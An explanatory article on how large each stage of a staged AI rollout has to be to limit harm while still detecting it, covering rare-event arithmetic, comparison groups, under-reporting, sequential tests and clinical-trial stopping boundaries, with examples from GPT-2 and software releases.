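# Sizing Staged AI Rollouts: Limiting Harm and Having Enough Data to Detect It

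## What a staged rollout is and what it is meant to achieve

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new system to a growing share of its eventual users and decides at each stage whether to widen the release, hold it or withdraw it. Software companies have long released browsers, operating systems and phone apps this way, and developers of AI models adopted the practice in 2019. The practice is appealing because a fault in the system reaches few people before the developer notices it.

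A small first stage limits how many people are harmed while it lasts, but it may include too few users for the developer to notice the harm. Suppose that a new AI system seriously harms one user in 10,000, and that the developer begins with 1,000 users. The chance that any of them is harmed is a little under 10 percent. The first stage will probably pass without incident, and the developer may take this as a good sign even though it has learned almost nothing. If it then releases the system to a million people, about 100 will be harmed. A first stage of 50,000 users would almost certainly have revealed the problem, though about five of them would have been harmed. Harm that falls mainly on one group is even harder to detect, since 1,000 users may include only 20 from a group that makes up 2 percent of the public.

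### Five terms and one example

An exposure is one unit of use in which harm could occur. In the case above it is a user; for other systems it may be a conversation, a loan decision or a mile of driving. The choice of unit matters because, if each user holds ten conversations a day, one harm in 10,000 conversations is a much worse record than one harm in 10,000 users.

The other four terms are easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose an AI assistant pays household bills, and one exposure is one user for one month. In an ordinary month, 10 in every 1,000 people miss a payment without the assistant. This is the baseline rate, the frequency of the same bad outcome without the new system. Now suppose the assistant has a fault that makes another 10 in every 1,000 users miss a payment. The harm rate, the probability that one exposure leads to the harm, is then 1 percent.

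Nobody can tell whether the fault caused a particular missed payment. A developer who gives the assistant to 1,000 people should expect about 20 missed payments if the fault exists and about 10 if it does not, but the actual count will vary by chance. The developer therefore needs a rule, such as raising the alarm at 17 or more missed payments. If there is no fault, chance alone will still produce 17 or more in about 3 percent of such rollouts, which is the false alarm rate. If the fault is real, the count will reach 17 in about 78 percent of rollouts, which is the power of the test, and the developer will miss the fault in the other 22 percent.

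With 100 users instead of 1,000, the developer would expect one missed payment without the fault and two with it. With so few users, no alarm rule has both a low false alarm rate and high power. Keeping the false alarm rate below 5 percent would mean waiting for four missed payments, and the power would drop to 14 percent. An alarm at three would raise the power to 32 percent, but also the false alarm rate to 8 percent.

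The harm in the opening case was easier to detect because anyone would recognise that the system had caused it. When the baseline rate is zero, a single case is enough to act on. But people lose money, receive bad advice and fall into crisis without AI, so many of the harms that matter here have to be detected as an increase over the baseline rate.

### Containing harm and learning about it

A staged rollout is meant to contain harm and to help a developer learn whether there is any. These purposes call for different stages, because the developer wants few exposures to contain harm but many to detect it, among people who resemble the eventual users.

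Engineers at the networking site LinkedIn have working rules that separate limiting damage from measuring effects. The company was running more than 5,000 experiments a year, most of them A/B tests, which divide users at random between a new version and the old one and compare the results. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) assign each purpose its own phase. The first small stages are for limiting damage, so low statistical power is acceptable there, and *SQR* tells colleagues not to keep a 5 percent stage open in the hope that some result becomes statistically significant. Measurement comes later, usually when half of the users have the new version, because two equal groups give the most precise comparison. An early stage at LinkedIn that turns up no problems therefore shows that nothing dramatic has gone wrong, but not that the feature is harmless.

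Xu and colleagues also show that a small stage can do more damage than a large one. In their example, a feature cuts revenue by 1 percent. With a tenth of users, the loss is too small to detect even after two weeks, while with half of users it can be detected within two days. Exposing a tenth of users for fourteen days is equivalent to exposing all users for 1.4 days, compared with one day for the larger stage, so the smaller stage loses more money and still doesn't detect the loss. The larger stage does less damage only because the loss can be detected so quickly. If a harm took six weeks to detect, half of all users would be exposed to it for six weeks, and an injury, unlike lost revenue, cannot be recovered.

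The two purposes also conflict over who should get the new version first. Volunteers and employees are the safer choice because they expect faults and report them in detail. But a sound experiment needs a random sample of ordinary users. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a study of software releases at Microsoft, counts this as an added risk because an undetected bug then affects people who never agreed to test the new version.

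### The forms a rollout takes

The simplest kind of staged rollout offers an update to a random percentage of users. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, a help page for developers on its Play app store, describes a system that picks users at random for each new release and lets the developer raise the percentage by hand. The Android Developers Blog (2018) gives an example in which a company's employees try an update first, a random 10 percent of users (10,000 people) can install it on Wednesday, and everyone can install it on Thursday if the crash reports look good. If all 10,000 installed it immediately, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once.

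Some people update immediately and others wait, so offering an update to a random sample of users often doesn't produce data from a random sample. The first day's data come from the people who were quickest to update or who use the product most. Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment leans towards heavy users. Developers on Google Play can also limit a rollout to certain countries, in which case the sample is random only within those countries.

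Microsoft usually stages a rollout through a series of rings. The product's developers and other staff volunteers come first, then employees more generally, then outside "insiders" who have signed up for early versions, and last the general public. The first ring may hold fewer than a hundred people. No ring before the last is a random sample of later users, and Xia and colleagues point out that a problem affecting only the kinds of people who are rare in a ring will probably go unnoticed there. Their remedy is to run a randomised comparison inside every ring. The users without the new feature supply a baseline rate for the same days and the same kind of people, so holidays and other outside events do not distort the result. Xia and colleagues report that monitoring without such a comparison reliably detects only changes of about 10 percent or more in measures such as the crash rate, while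 monitoring with a comparison and enough users can often detect changes below 1 percent. The comparison is valid for the people in the ring but cannot show what will happen to people outside it.

Selected partners are even less like a random sample, because the developer picks them, often for their expertise or their need. They may find faults that ordinary users would never describe, but they will also use the system in their own way. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, in order to reveal a wider range of uses. The selection would then be broader, though still not random. Having a third party choose would also protect auditors who might otherwise fear losing access after an unflattering report.

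A developer can also stage the functions or the model instead of the people. If the developer restricts features, many people receive the system at once, but some of its abilities stay blocked. The users may well be typical, but the restrictions make their uses atypical, and a harm that needs a blocked function cannot occur until the developer unblocks it. If the developer releases smaller models first, everyone may have access from the start, but to a weaker version. The developer then has to extrapolate from that version to the full system.

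Even when a product is released to everyone, its first users can differ from those who come later. Economists who sorted users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT by first name found that about 80 percent of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023, a few months after its launch, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). OpenAI reports that by July 2025, 52 percent of users with classifiable names had typically feminine ones. First names are a rough guide to gender, but the gap is wide. A random sample of 1,000 users would have included about 200 women in early 2023 and more than 500 in July 2025.

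### Widen, hold, repair or withdraw

At the end of each stage, someone has to decide what to do next, such as widening the rollout to more people. Xia and colleagues recommend writing down the conditions for widening beforehand and changing them from ring to ring. In the smallest rings, there should be no serious bug that worsens crash rates or similar measures by more than about 10 percent. In the later rings, the feature should harm no important measure and show some sign of doing good.

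Holding a rollout means adding no more users. When a developer halts a rollout on Google Play, nobody else gets the new version, but Google notes that people who already have it stay on it. The number of exposed users therefore stops growing, but if exposure is counted in days of use, it keeps growing until the developer ships a corrected version.

Withdrawal means taking the new version away from the people who have it. Microsoft's teams can set their system to shut down a rollout automatically if a key measure worsens dramatically. They then look for the bug and start again with a repaired version. The repair can also be a redesign. In a low-stakes case from 2017, the team behind Word for Android tested a new default view, which enlarged the text for easier editing, on its volunteers. Most of those who sent comments liked it. But an experiment run at the same time showed that only people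 who had created or edited a document, about 30 percent of the total, were using the app more. Those who only opened and read documents, the majority, were using it less and were also the least likely to send comments. The number of people who left the default view within five seconds of opening a document rose by 13 percent. The team settled on a milder version, which opened a document in the new view only if the user had last closed it in that view.

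### GPT-2 and the changing sense of "staged release"

The first well-known staged release of a language model was OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model in February and explained that the company was withholding the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse, or to impersonate others. OpenAI instead published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8 percent of the full size. According to MIT Technology Review, the company began to call its policy a "staged release" only in May. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the larger versions under agreements with the company.

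Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's texts. The scores rose with model size, from 6.07 out of ten for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to publish the full model. Another partner, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. The partners could have done both studies without any public release.

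The public stages could add evidence of actual misuse, and by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of any. This is weak reassurance because anyone could download the published versions and run them privately, so OpenAI had no count of exposures, and people who misuse a model have reason to hide it. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It also could not withdraw a version once others had copies.

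The staged release of GPT-2 was meant to limit harm by delaying access to the full model, but the delay became less useful as other developers built similar models. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model five times as large. OpenAI completed the release in November, partly to give other developers a full test case of a staged release.

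Since then, developers have come to run their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them, so that they can monitor, restrict or cut off their use. "Staged release" now usually means that one model reaches more people, or gains more functions, over time. The term has no agreed definition beyond that. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the intervals between stages as time for monitoring and research, and says substantial research takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. It also reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and that the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

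The limited releases of 2026 mix these forms. In April, Anthropic gave some fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public with some functions blocked, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The first users were not a random sample of the later ones in any of these cases.

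## How many people must be exposed before a rare harm shows

Suppose that a system harms each user with probability p, that one user's luck has no bearing on another's, and that anyone would recognise the harm when it happened. One user escapes with probability 1 − p, and n users all escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the opening example of 1,000 users and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 9.5 percent. The number of exposures needed for a chance c of seeing a harm is n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), which comes from setting the expression equal to c and solving for n. For small p, this is very close to −ln(1 − c) / p. For a 95 percent chance, −ln(1 − c) is 3.0, so n is about 3/p.

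| Harm rate | Exposures for a 50% chance of at least one harm | For an 80% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 161 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 16,094 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 160,943 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 1,609,438 | 2,995,731 |

In every row of the last column, the number of exposures multiplied by the harm rate is about three. Detecting a rarer harm therefore requires exposing more people, but a stage with a 95 percent chance of revealing the harm will still harm about three people on average, whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

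One case may not convince anybody, and seeing more cases requires more people. For a harm of 1 in 10,000, a table on the Chinese University of Hong Kong's website gives 47,439 people for a 95 percent chance of at least two cases and 62,960 for at least three. Clinical trials are often much smaller. According to ssutil's *Power for rare events*, a guide to software for planning trials, 1,500 people give a 78 percent chance of at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction, but only a 19 percent chance of at least three.

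### What a clean record rules out

More often, a developer has seen no harm in n exposures and wants to know how high the harm rate could still be. By the rule of three, rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at 95 percent confidence. If the rate were 3/n, the probability of seeing no harm would be only about 5 percent, and at any higher rate it would be even lower. After 1,000 exposures without harm, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 333.

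The usual reference for the rule is *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), published in the medical journal JAMA. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) dates the rule's first discussion in medicine to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without a death or complication. A developer content with 90 percent confidence can use a limit of 2.3/n, as *SignalCount* (2026) does for a system that estimates how many records in a collection fit a description. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

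The limit is the highest plausible rate and should not be used as a forecast. A developer that has seen no harm in 1,000 exposures has no reason to expect 3,000 harms among its first million users. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious limit in later decisions can backfire, and recommends starting from what people already know about the risk. Without such knowledge, the best guess depends heavily on the starting assumption. After the same 1,000 exposures without harm, two standard ways of expressing complete ignorance give estimates of about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

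Under this rule, a short safety test of an AI system can exclude only relatively high rates of harm. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still comply with about 1 in 170 requests of that kind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. If one model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts and a safer one does so once in 2,000, the first has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts and the second has a 77 percent chance. Because both are likely to pass, a pass is weak evidence that a model is the safer one. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the safer model would be about 14 times as likely to pass as the other.

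The limit also depends on what counts as an exposure. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found no failure to give crisis resources to a user at risk of suicide or self-harm. By the rule of three, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 0.5 percent of conversations. But only six of the 600 users had shown such risk. If only conversations with people at risk count as exposures, then n is six. The rule of three is too rough for so small a number, but an exact calculation shows that the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 39 percent. A wider audit, which used an automated screen to pick conversations for the clinicians, found three failures among 20,000 conversations. At that rate, a random sample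 of 600 would contain no failures 91 percent of the time.

Exposures must also be roughly independent. A developer learns less from a thousand conversations with the same ten users than from a thousand conversations with different people. The sample has to resemble later use as well, and in many rollouts the early rings and selected partners do not.

The rule covers a kind of harm defined beforehand, or all kinds together if none has occurred. It does not cover new kinds of failure once others have appeared. Suppose a coding agent fails in ten of 1,000 sessions, each time in a different way. For any particular failure that has not occurred, the limit is still 0.3 percent. But there may be many such failures, so the chance that the next session brings a new one can be higher. A standard estimate of that chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions, which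 here is 1 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can set a useful limit on this chance before seeing the data, since the remaining failures may be so varied that almost every session brings a new one. The paper's method computes a limit from the failures observed so far, and testing can stop once that limit is low enough.

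### Harms that also happen without the system

Before the mass vaccinations against swine flu, *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety* (Black, 2009) calculated that 397 of every million vaccinated pregnant women would coincidentally miscarry within a day of the injection. Investigators therefore could not tell from even a hundred miscarriages whether the vaccine was harmful without comparing the number with the baseline rate.

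The comparison needs two groups (or arms), one with the system and one without. Write p₀ for the baseline rate and p₁ for the rate among users of the system. For groups of equal size, the number of people required in each is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5 percent false alarm rate in a one-sided test for an increase, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80 percent power. The square of their sum is 6.18. The term in square brackets is the chance variation in the two groups. The denominator is the square of the difference to be detected, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

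If the baseline rate is 1 in 10,000 and the system doubles it, the terms in square brackets sum to 0.00029995 and the squared difference is 0.00000001, so each group needs about 185,000 people. The developer should then expect about 37 bad outcomes among its users and 18 or 19 in the other group. A test for a change in either direction would need about 235,000 people per group. If the harm never occurred without the system, and the system caused it in 1 in 10,000 users, about 30,000 users would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Kaur applies the same kind of calculation to AI models and finds that detecting a fall in the rate of harmful output from 1 percent to 0.5 percent requires 3,679 prompts per model.

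People in the comparison group do not use the system, so adding more of them exposes nobody to harm. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a web tool from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, uses a formula that allows k people without the system for every person with it:

n = [z₁√((1 + 1/k) p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)/k)]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of exposed people and p̄ is the average rate across both groups. For the same doubling, the formula gives these numbers:

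| People without the system per user | Users needed | People without the system | Extra harms among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185,000 | 185,000 | 19 |
| 4 | 107,000 | 429,000 | 11 |
| 10 | 91,000 | 913,000 | 9 |
| No limit | 80,000 | No limit | 8 |

A much larger comparison group can thus cut the number of users needed by more than half, and most of that reduction comes from the first few comparison people added per user. The reduction is limited because the number of harms among users still varies by chance. LinkedIn prefers equal halves, but these are best only when the total number of people is fixed. A developer worried about injuries wants to minimise the number of users, and early in a rollout nearly everyone is still without the new system. But the comparison is fair only if people are assigned to the system at random.

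Hammad and colleagues observe that a higher background rate can make an added risk easier to detect. This is true when the system multiplies the background rate. For example, detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 18,500 people per group. But when the system adds a fixed amount to that rate, the added harm becomes harder to detect as the background rate rises. Detecting an extra 1 in 10,000 takes about 1.3 million people per group if the background rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 12 million if it is 1 in 100. Financial losses or personal crises among chatbot users may follow this second pattern.

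When an outcome is very rare, a trial with no cases may still be consistent with a large relative increase in risk. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, without a case of liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one case per 1,000 patient-years. If the background rate is one per 100,000, the trial has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold.

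### Missed reports and late decisions

The calculations so far assume that the developer hears of every harm, but usually it hears of only a fraction d. The chance that one exposure leads to a harm the developer hears of is p × d, so if it hears of none in n exposures, the harm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/(d × n). If the developer hears of one harm in ten, the rate could be 3 percent even when 1,000 users produce no reports, and detecting a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users takes 300,000 users instead of 30,000.

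A recorded fraction of a tenth is realistic for medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, compared the reactions reported to official schemes with those researchers found by looking for them. Across 37 studies, a median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported. For specific serious reactions, the figure was still 85 percent. The recorded fraction also varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national monitoring programme, and a single-centre Australian study in which 72 percent of severe skin reactions were reported.

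Nobody knows what fraction of AI harms are reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and general warnings, it found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. These are lower limits, and we cannot turn them into a rate without a count of the actual cases. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can find harms that a public database misses by searching conversations for those that no user reports, as the makers of Ash did, although the logs will not include what users do after closing the chat.

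In a comparison of two groups, a low recorded fraction reduces both counts. If only one tenth of harms are recorded (d = 0.1), detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 would take 1.85 million people per group instead of 185,000. If users of the new system are also quicker to report problems than other people, the comparison may produce a false alarm.

The detection lag L is the time between a harm and a decision that takes it into account. A simple model shows how the lag and the recorded fraction affect a rollout. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a system has r exposures a day and that its developer withdraws it in response to the first recorded harm, L days after that harm occurs. On average, 1/d harms happen up to and including the first that anyone records. During the lag, the system goes on causing r × p harms a day. The expected total is therefore roughly

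1/d + r × p × L

The second term is the familiar rule that expected failures equal the volume of use times the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this rule to language models. The model assumes that r is constant, that harms are independent and occur immediately after exposure, and that every harm is equally likely to be recorded. It also assumes that there are no background cases, that withdrawal ends the harm, and that there are enough users for the rollout to continue until a harm is recorded.

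Let p be 1 in 10,000, d one tenth and L ten days.

| Exposures per day | Average wait for the first harm that enters the record | Average time until withdrawal | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 days | 110 days | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 20 days | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 11 days | 110 |

The slowest of these rollouts harms about 99 fewer people than the fastest, but the developer takes 110 days on average to withdraw the system instead of 11. In the fastest rollout, with 100,000 exposures a day, the first harm is recorded after one day on average, and the lag before withdrawal adds another ten.

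At 1,000 exposures a day, a 30-day first stage would harm three people on average, but 74 percent of the time it would end with no harm recorded.

Slowing the rollout further prevents few additional harms. At 100 exposures a day, the expected number of harms falls only from 11 to 10.1, while the average wait for the first recorded harm grows to 1,000 days.

Software engineers often deal with faults so common that they appear almost immediately. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to testing new software on a small share of traffic, gives the example of a fault that makes 20 percent of requests fail. If the new version receives 5 percent of traffic, only 1 percent of all requests fail. The guide assumes that detection and withdrawal take about as long in a small release as in a full one, which is reasonable for a fault this common because either release will produce errors within moments.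 For a rare harm, a release to 5 percent of users takes on average 20 times as long as a full release to produce its first case, so the two releases have caused the same average number of harms when their first cases appear.

### When a slow rollout protects people

If every harm were seen and attributed at once, d would be 1 and L would be zero, and the formula would give one expected harm at any speed. A developer with 100,000 exposures a day would harm one person within hours and then withdraw the system, while a developer with 1,000 a day would reach the same point after about ten days. The slower rollout would spare almost no one unless the developer found the fault some other way first. Faults that strike many users at the same moment are an exception, because they harm everyone who has the system before anyone can react.

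With a lag, a slower rollout does protect people, because fewer exposures occur before the developer learns of the harm. How much it protects them depends on which term of the formula is larger. The terms are equal when r is 1/(d × p × L), or 10,000 exposures a day in the example. Above that pace, most of the harm happens during the lag and slowing down prevents much of it, but below it, slowing down mainly postpones the discovery. Since p is unknown before the rollout, a developer can only calculate this pace for harm rates it considers plausible.

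Missed reports and background cases raise the number of people who must be harmed before the evidence is adequate, whatever the pace of the rollout. If the rate of a harm doubles from 1 in 10,000, detecting the increase with a single comparison at the end of a stage requires about 19 extra harms with groups of equal size, or about eight with an unlimited comparison group. If only a tenth of cases are recorded, these numbers rise to about 185 and 80. A stage small enough to cause fewer harms than this will probably end before the increase is clear. Checking the results as they arrive can allow an earlier decision, but only with a test designed for repeated checking.

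Some harms are so serious that even one is too many. A stage with just a 50 percent chance of revealing such a harm causes 0.7 of them on average. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million takes three million exposures without a case. The same arithmetic, counting each mile as an exposure, gives the often-quoted figure of 275 million miles without a death for self-driving cars. For harms too rare for any feasible number of test prompts to rule out, Kaur argues that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence.

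## Tests that watch the results as they arrive

A developer that compares its users with other people only at the end of a stage leaves any fault in place until then. Checking every day would be safer, but an ordinary statistical test has its stated false alarm rate only if the developer runs it once, on a number of exposures chosen beforehand. Suppose a system does no harm, and its developer runs a test with a 5 percent threshold after each fifth of a stage, raising the alarm at the first significant result. The overall false alarm rate is about 14 percent, because random variation could produce a significant result in any of the five tests. The rate would be 23 percent if the tests were independent, but each one includes all the data from the earlier tests.

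With ten looks, the false-alarm rate rises to nearly 20 percent. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson, a medical statistician, with this calculation and with a remedy, which is to use a threshold of 1.07 percent at every look to keep the overall rate at 5 percent. McPherson also wanted trial protocols to state the number and timing of the looks in advance. A developer that keeps applying an ordinary test with no limit on the number of looks will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the system is harmless.

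A sequential test allows repeated checks as data arrive without raising the false alarm rate above its limit. Types of sequential test differ in how early they can stop, how strong their assumptions are and how much power they lose.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test at Columbia University in the 1940s for industrial quality control. It compares two exact hypotheses. For example, a developer might want to know whether the system has doubled the rate of a bad outcome from a known baseline p₀ of 1 in 10,000 to a rate p₁ of 2 in 10,000.

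After each exposure, the developer calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate has doubled, divided by their probability if it has not. With x bad outcomes in n exposures, the ratio is

LR = (p₁/p₀)^x × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − x) ≈ 2^x × e^(−n/10,000)

The ratio starts at 1. Each bad outcome doubles it, and each exposure without one lowers it by about 0.01 percent.

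The developer then compares the ratio with two boundaries. Write α for the permitted false alarm rate and β for the permitted chance of missing the harm, which is 1 minus the power. Wald's boundaries are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

For 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power, A is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and B is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. If the ratio reaches 16, the developer raises the alarm. If it falls to 0.21, the developer stops and concludes that the rate has not doubled. Otherwise, the test continues.

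If the fifth bad outcome comes after 6,000 exposures, the ratio is 32 × e^(−0.6), or 17.6, and the developer raises the alarm. If the fifth comes only after 20,000 exposures, the ratio is 4.3 and the test continues. If the first 15,600 exposures bring no bad outcome, the ratio falls below 0.21 and the test ends without an alarm.

The average length of the test follows from the logarithm of the ratio. If the harm is real, this logarithm ends near ln A in 80 percent of rollouts and near ln B in the rest, so it averages 0.8 × 2.773 − 0.2 × 1.558, or 1.906, at the end. It rises by an average of p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) − (p₁ − p₀), or 0.0000386, per exposure, so it takes about 49,000 exposures on average to reach that value. If there is no harm, the same calculation gives about 44,000. A single test at the end of the stage needs about 80,000 exposures in either case. If the harm is real, the sequential test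 therefore ends after about five extra bad outcomes on average, compared with eight for the single test.

Both figures are approximations. The single-test figure treats a small count of cases as normally distributed. An exact calculation gives 73 percent power at 80,000 exposures, with an alarm at 14 cases, and reaching 80 percent power takes about 91,000 exposures. Wald's calculation assumes that the ratio stops exactly on a boundary, but a bad outcome doubles the ratio and usually carries it past 16. Allowing for this raises the average number of exposures when the harm is real to about 54,000 and lowers the false alarm rate to about 4 percent. With either the approximate or the corrected figures, Wald's test needs on average about 40 percent fewer exposures than the single test when the harm is real.

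Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer exposures on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. A particular rollout may still run well past 80,000 exposures. The test needs the most exposures on average when the true rate lies between the rates in the two hypotheses. If the system raises the rate by 44 percent instead of doubling it, the test needs an average of between 60,000 and 70,000 exposures.

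The test also depends on an accurate baseline. If the true baseline rate is 1.5 in 10,000 and the developer believes it is 1, a harmless system will set off the alarm about 40 percent of the time. A randomised comparison group removes this danger. With two equal groups, the developer tracks the share of bad outcomes that come from users of the system. The expected share is half if there is no harm and two thirds if the rate has doubled. Wald's method then needs about 112,000 people per group on average if the harm is real, compared with 185,000 for a single test.

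### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials usually test the data at a few planned interim looks instead of after every patient. Each look has a threshold, the level of evidence that halts the trial, and together these thresholds form a stopping boundary. Two classic boundaries differ in how they spread the permitted false alarms across the looks. Stuart Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's is extremely strict at first and relaxes later. The thresholds below are for five equally spaced looks and an overall two-sided false alarm rate of 5 percent.

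| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Suppose each group has 200 people at the first look, and 20 in the comparison group have had a bad outcome. The trial would stop at 37 bad outcomes in the treated group under Pocock's boundary, and at 56 under O'Brien and Fleming's.

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is strict at the start and loses very little power. To keep 80 percent power, a trial with five looks needs a maximum sample size about 3 percent larger than a trial with a single test. With Pocock's boundary, the maximum is about 23 percent larger, although the trial will often stop long before reaching it if the effect is strong.

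Both boundaries assume a fixed timetable. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this assumption. The statistician decides in advance how much of the 5 percent false alarm rate the trial may use by the time it has collected any given share of its data. Looks can then happen at any time, and the threshold at each one depends on how much has become available since the last. After a fifth of the data are in, a common rule that approximates the O'Brien-Fleming boundary allows the trial to use about 0.001 percentage points, while one that approximates Pocock's allows about 1.5.

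Alpha spending normally requires a planned end, which a rollout may not have. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) extends it to tests with no planned end by dividing the allowed false alarm rate among the looks in a geometric series. In the simplest such series, the first look gets 2.5 percent, the second 1.25 percent and so on, so the total never exceeds 5 percent, but the tenth gets only 0.005 percent. The paper's method also requires a significant result to recur before it counts, which avoids having to model how the results of successive looks depend on one another.

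### Why harm needs a looser boundary

A boundary that is very strict early on suits claims of benefit, because a trial that stops at the first sign of benefit tends to exaggerate the effect. It stops when the results happen to be extreme. Stopping early also leaves less time to observe side effects. The FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns of both problems. If the benefit is real, continuing the trial delays a good treatment for the comparison group but gives doctors and regulators better evidence.

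Continuing to test a harmful treatment injures more participants to strengthen proof of harm, but withholding a new treatment does not require such strong proof. Stopping for harm also cannot produce a false claim of benefit, so a trial can loosen its boundary for harm without weakening any later evidence of benefit.

Many trials therefore use two boundaries, such as O'Brien–Fleming for benefit and one closer to Pocock's for harm. In the example with 200 people per group, a harm boundary with a one-sided false alarm rate of 5 percent, spread over five looks using Pocock's method, would stop the trial at 35 bad outcomes against 20. Such a boundary also makes the trial more likely to abandon a good treatment because of an unlucky start.

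A developer widening a rollout is in a similar position. A false alarm leads to a pause and an investigation, after which the rollout can resume, but a harm that the test misses continues. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a poor choice here because it has almost no chance of raising an alarm in the first stage.

An early estimate of the harm rate can be too high even when the alarm is right. In the example of Wald's test, an alarm at the fifth case can occur only within the first 6,900 or so exposures, so the observed rate is at least 7 in 10,000 even though the true rate is 2 in 10,000. The developer has good reason to stop but should not report 7 in 10,000 as the harm rate.

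### Data monitoring committees

Someone has to look at the interim results and decide what a crossed boundary means. In many large trials this is a data monitoring committee, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the outcome. The committee sees each group's results, which the sponsor and the treating doctors do not, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The results are kept confidential because doctors who knew that one group was doing better might enrol different patients or treat them differently.

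Committees generally treat boundaries as guides. They may stop a trial over a cluster of liver injuries before any boundary is reached, or let it continue even after an excess of headaches crosses one. The FDA draft asks sponsors to discuss the planned rules with the committee before the trial begins, and recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from those rules. In the draft's example of such a departure, the plan is to keep the more effective of two doses, but the interim data suggest that both work equally well and that the higher one has an unexpected safety problem.

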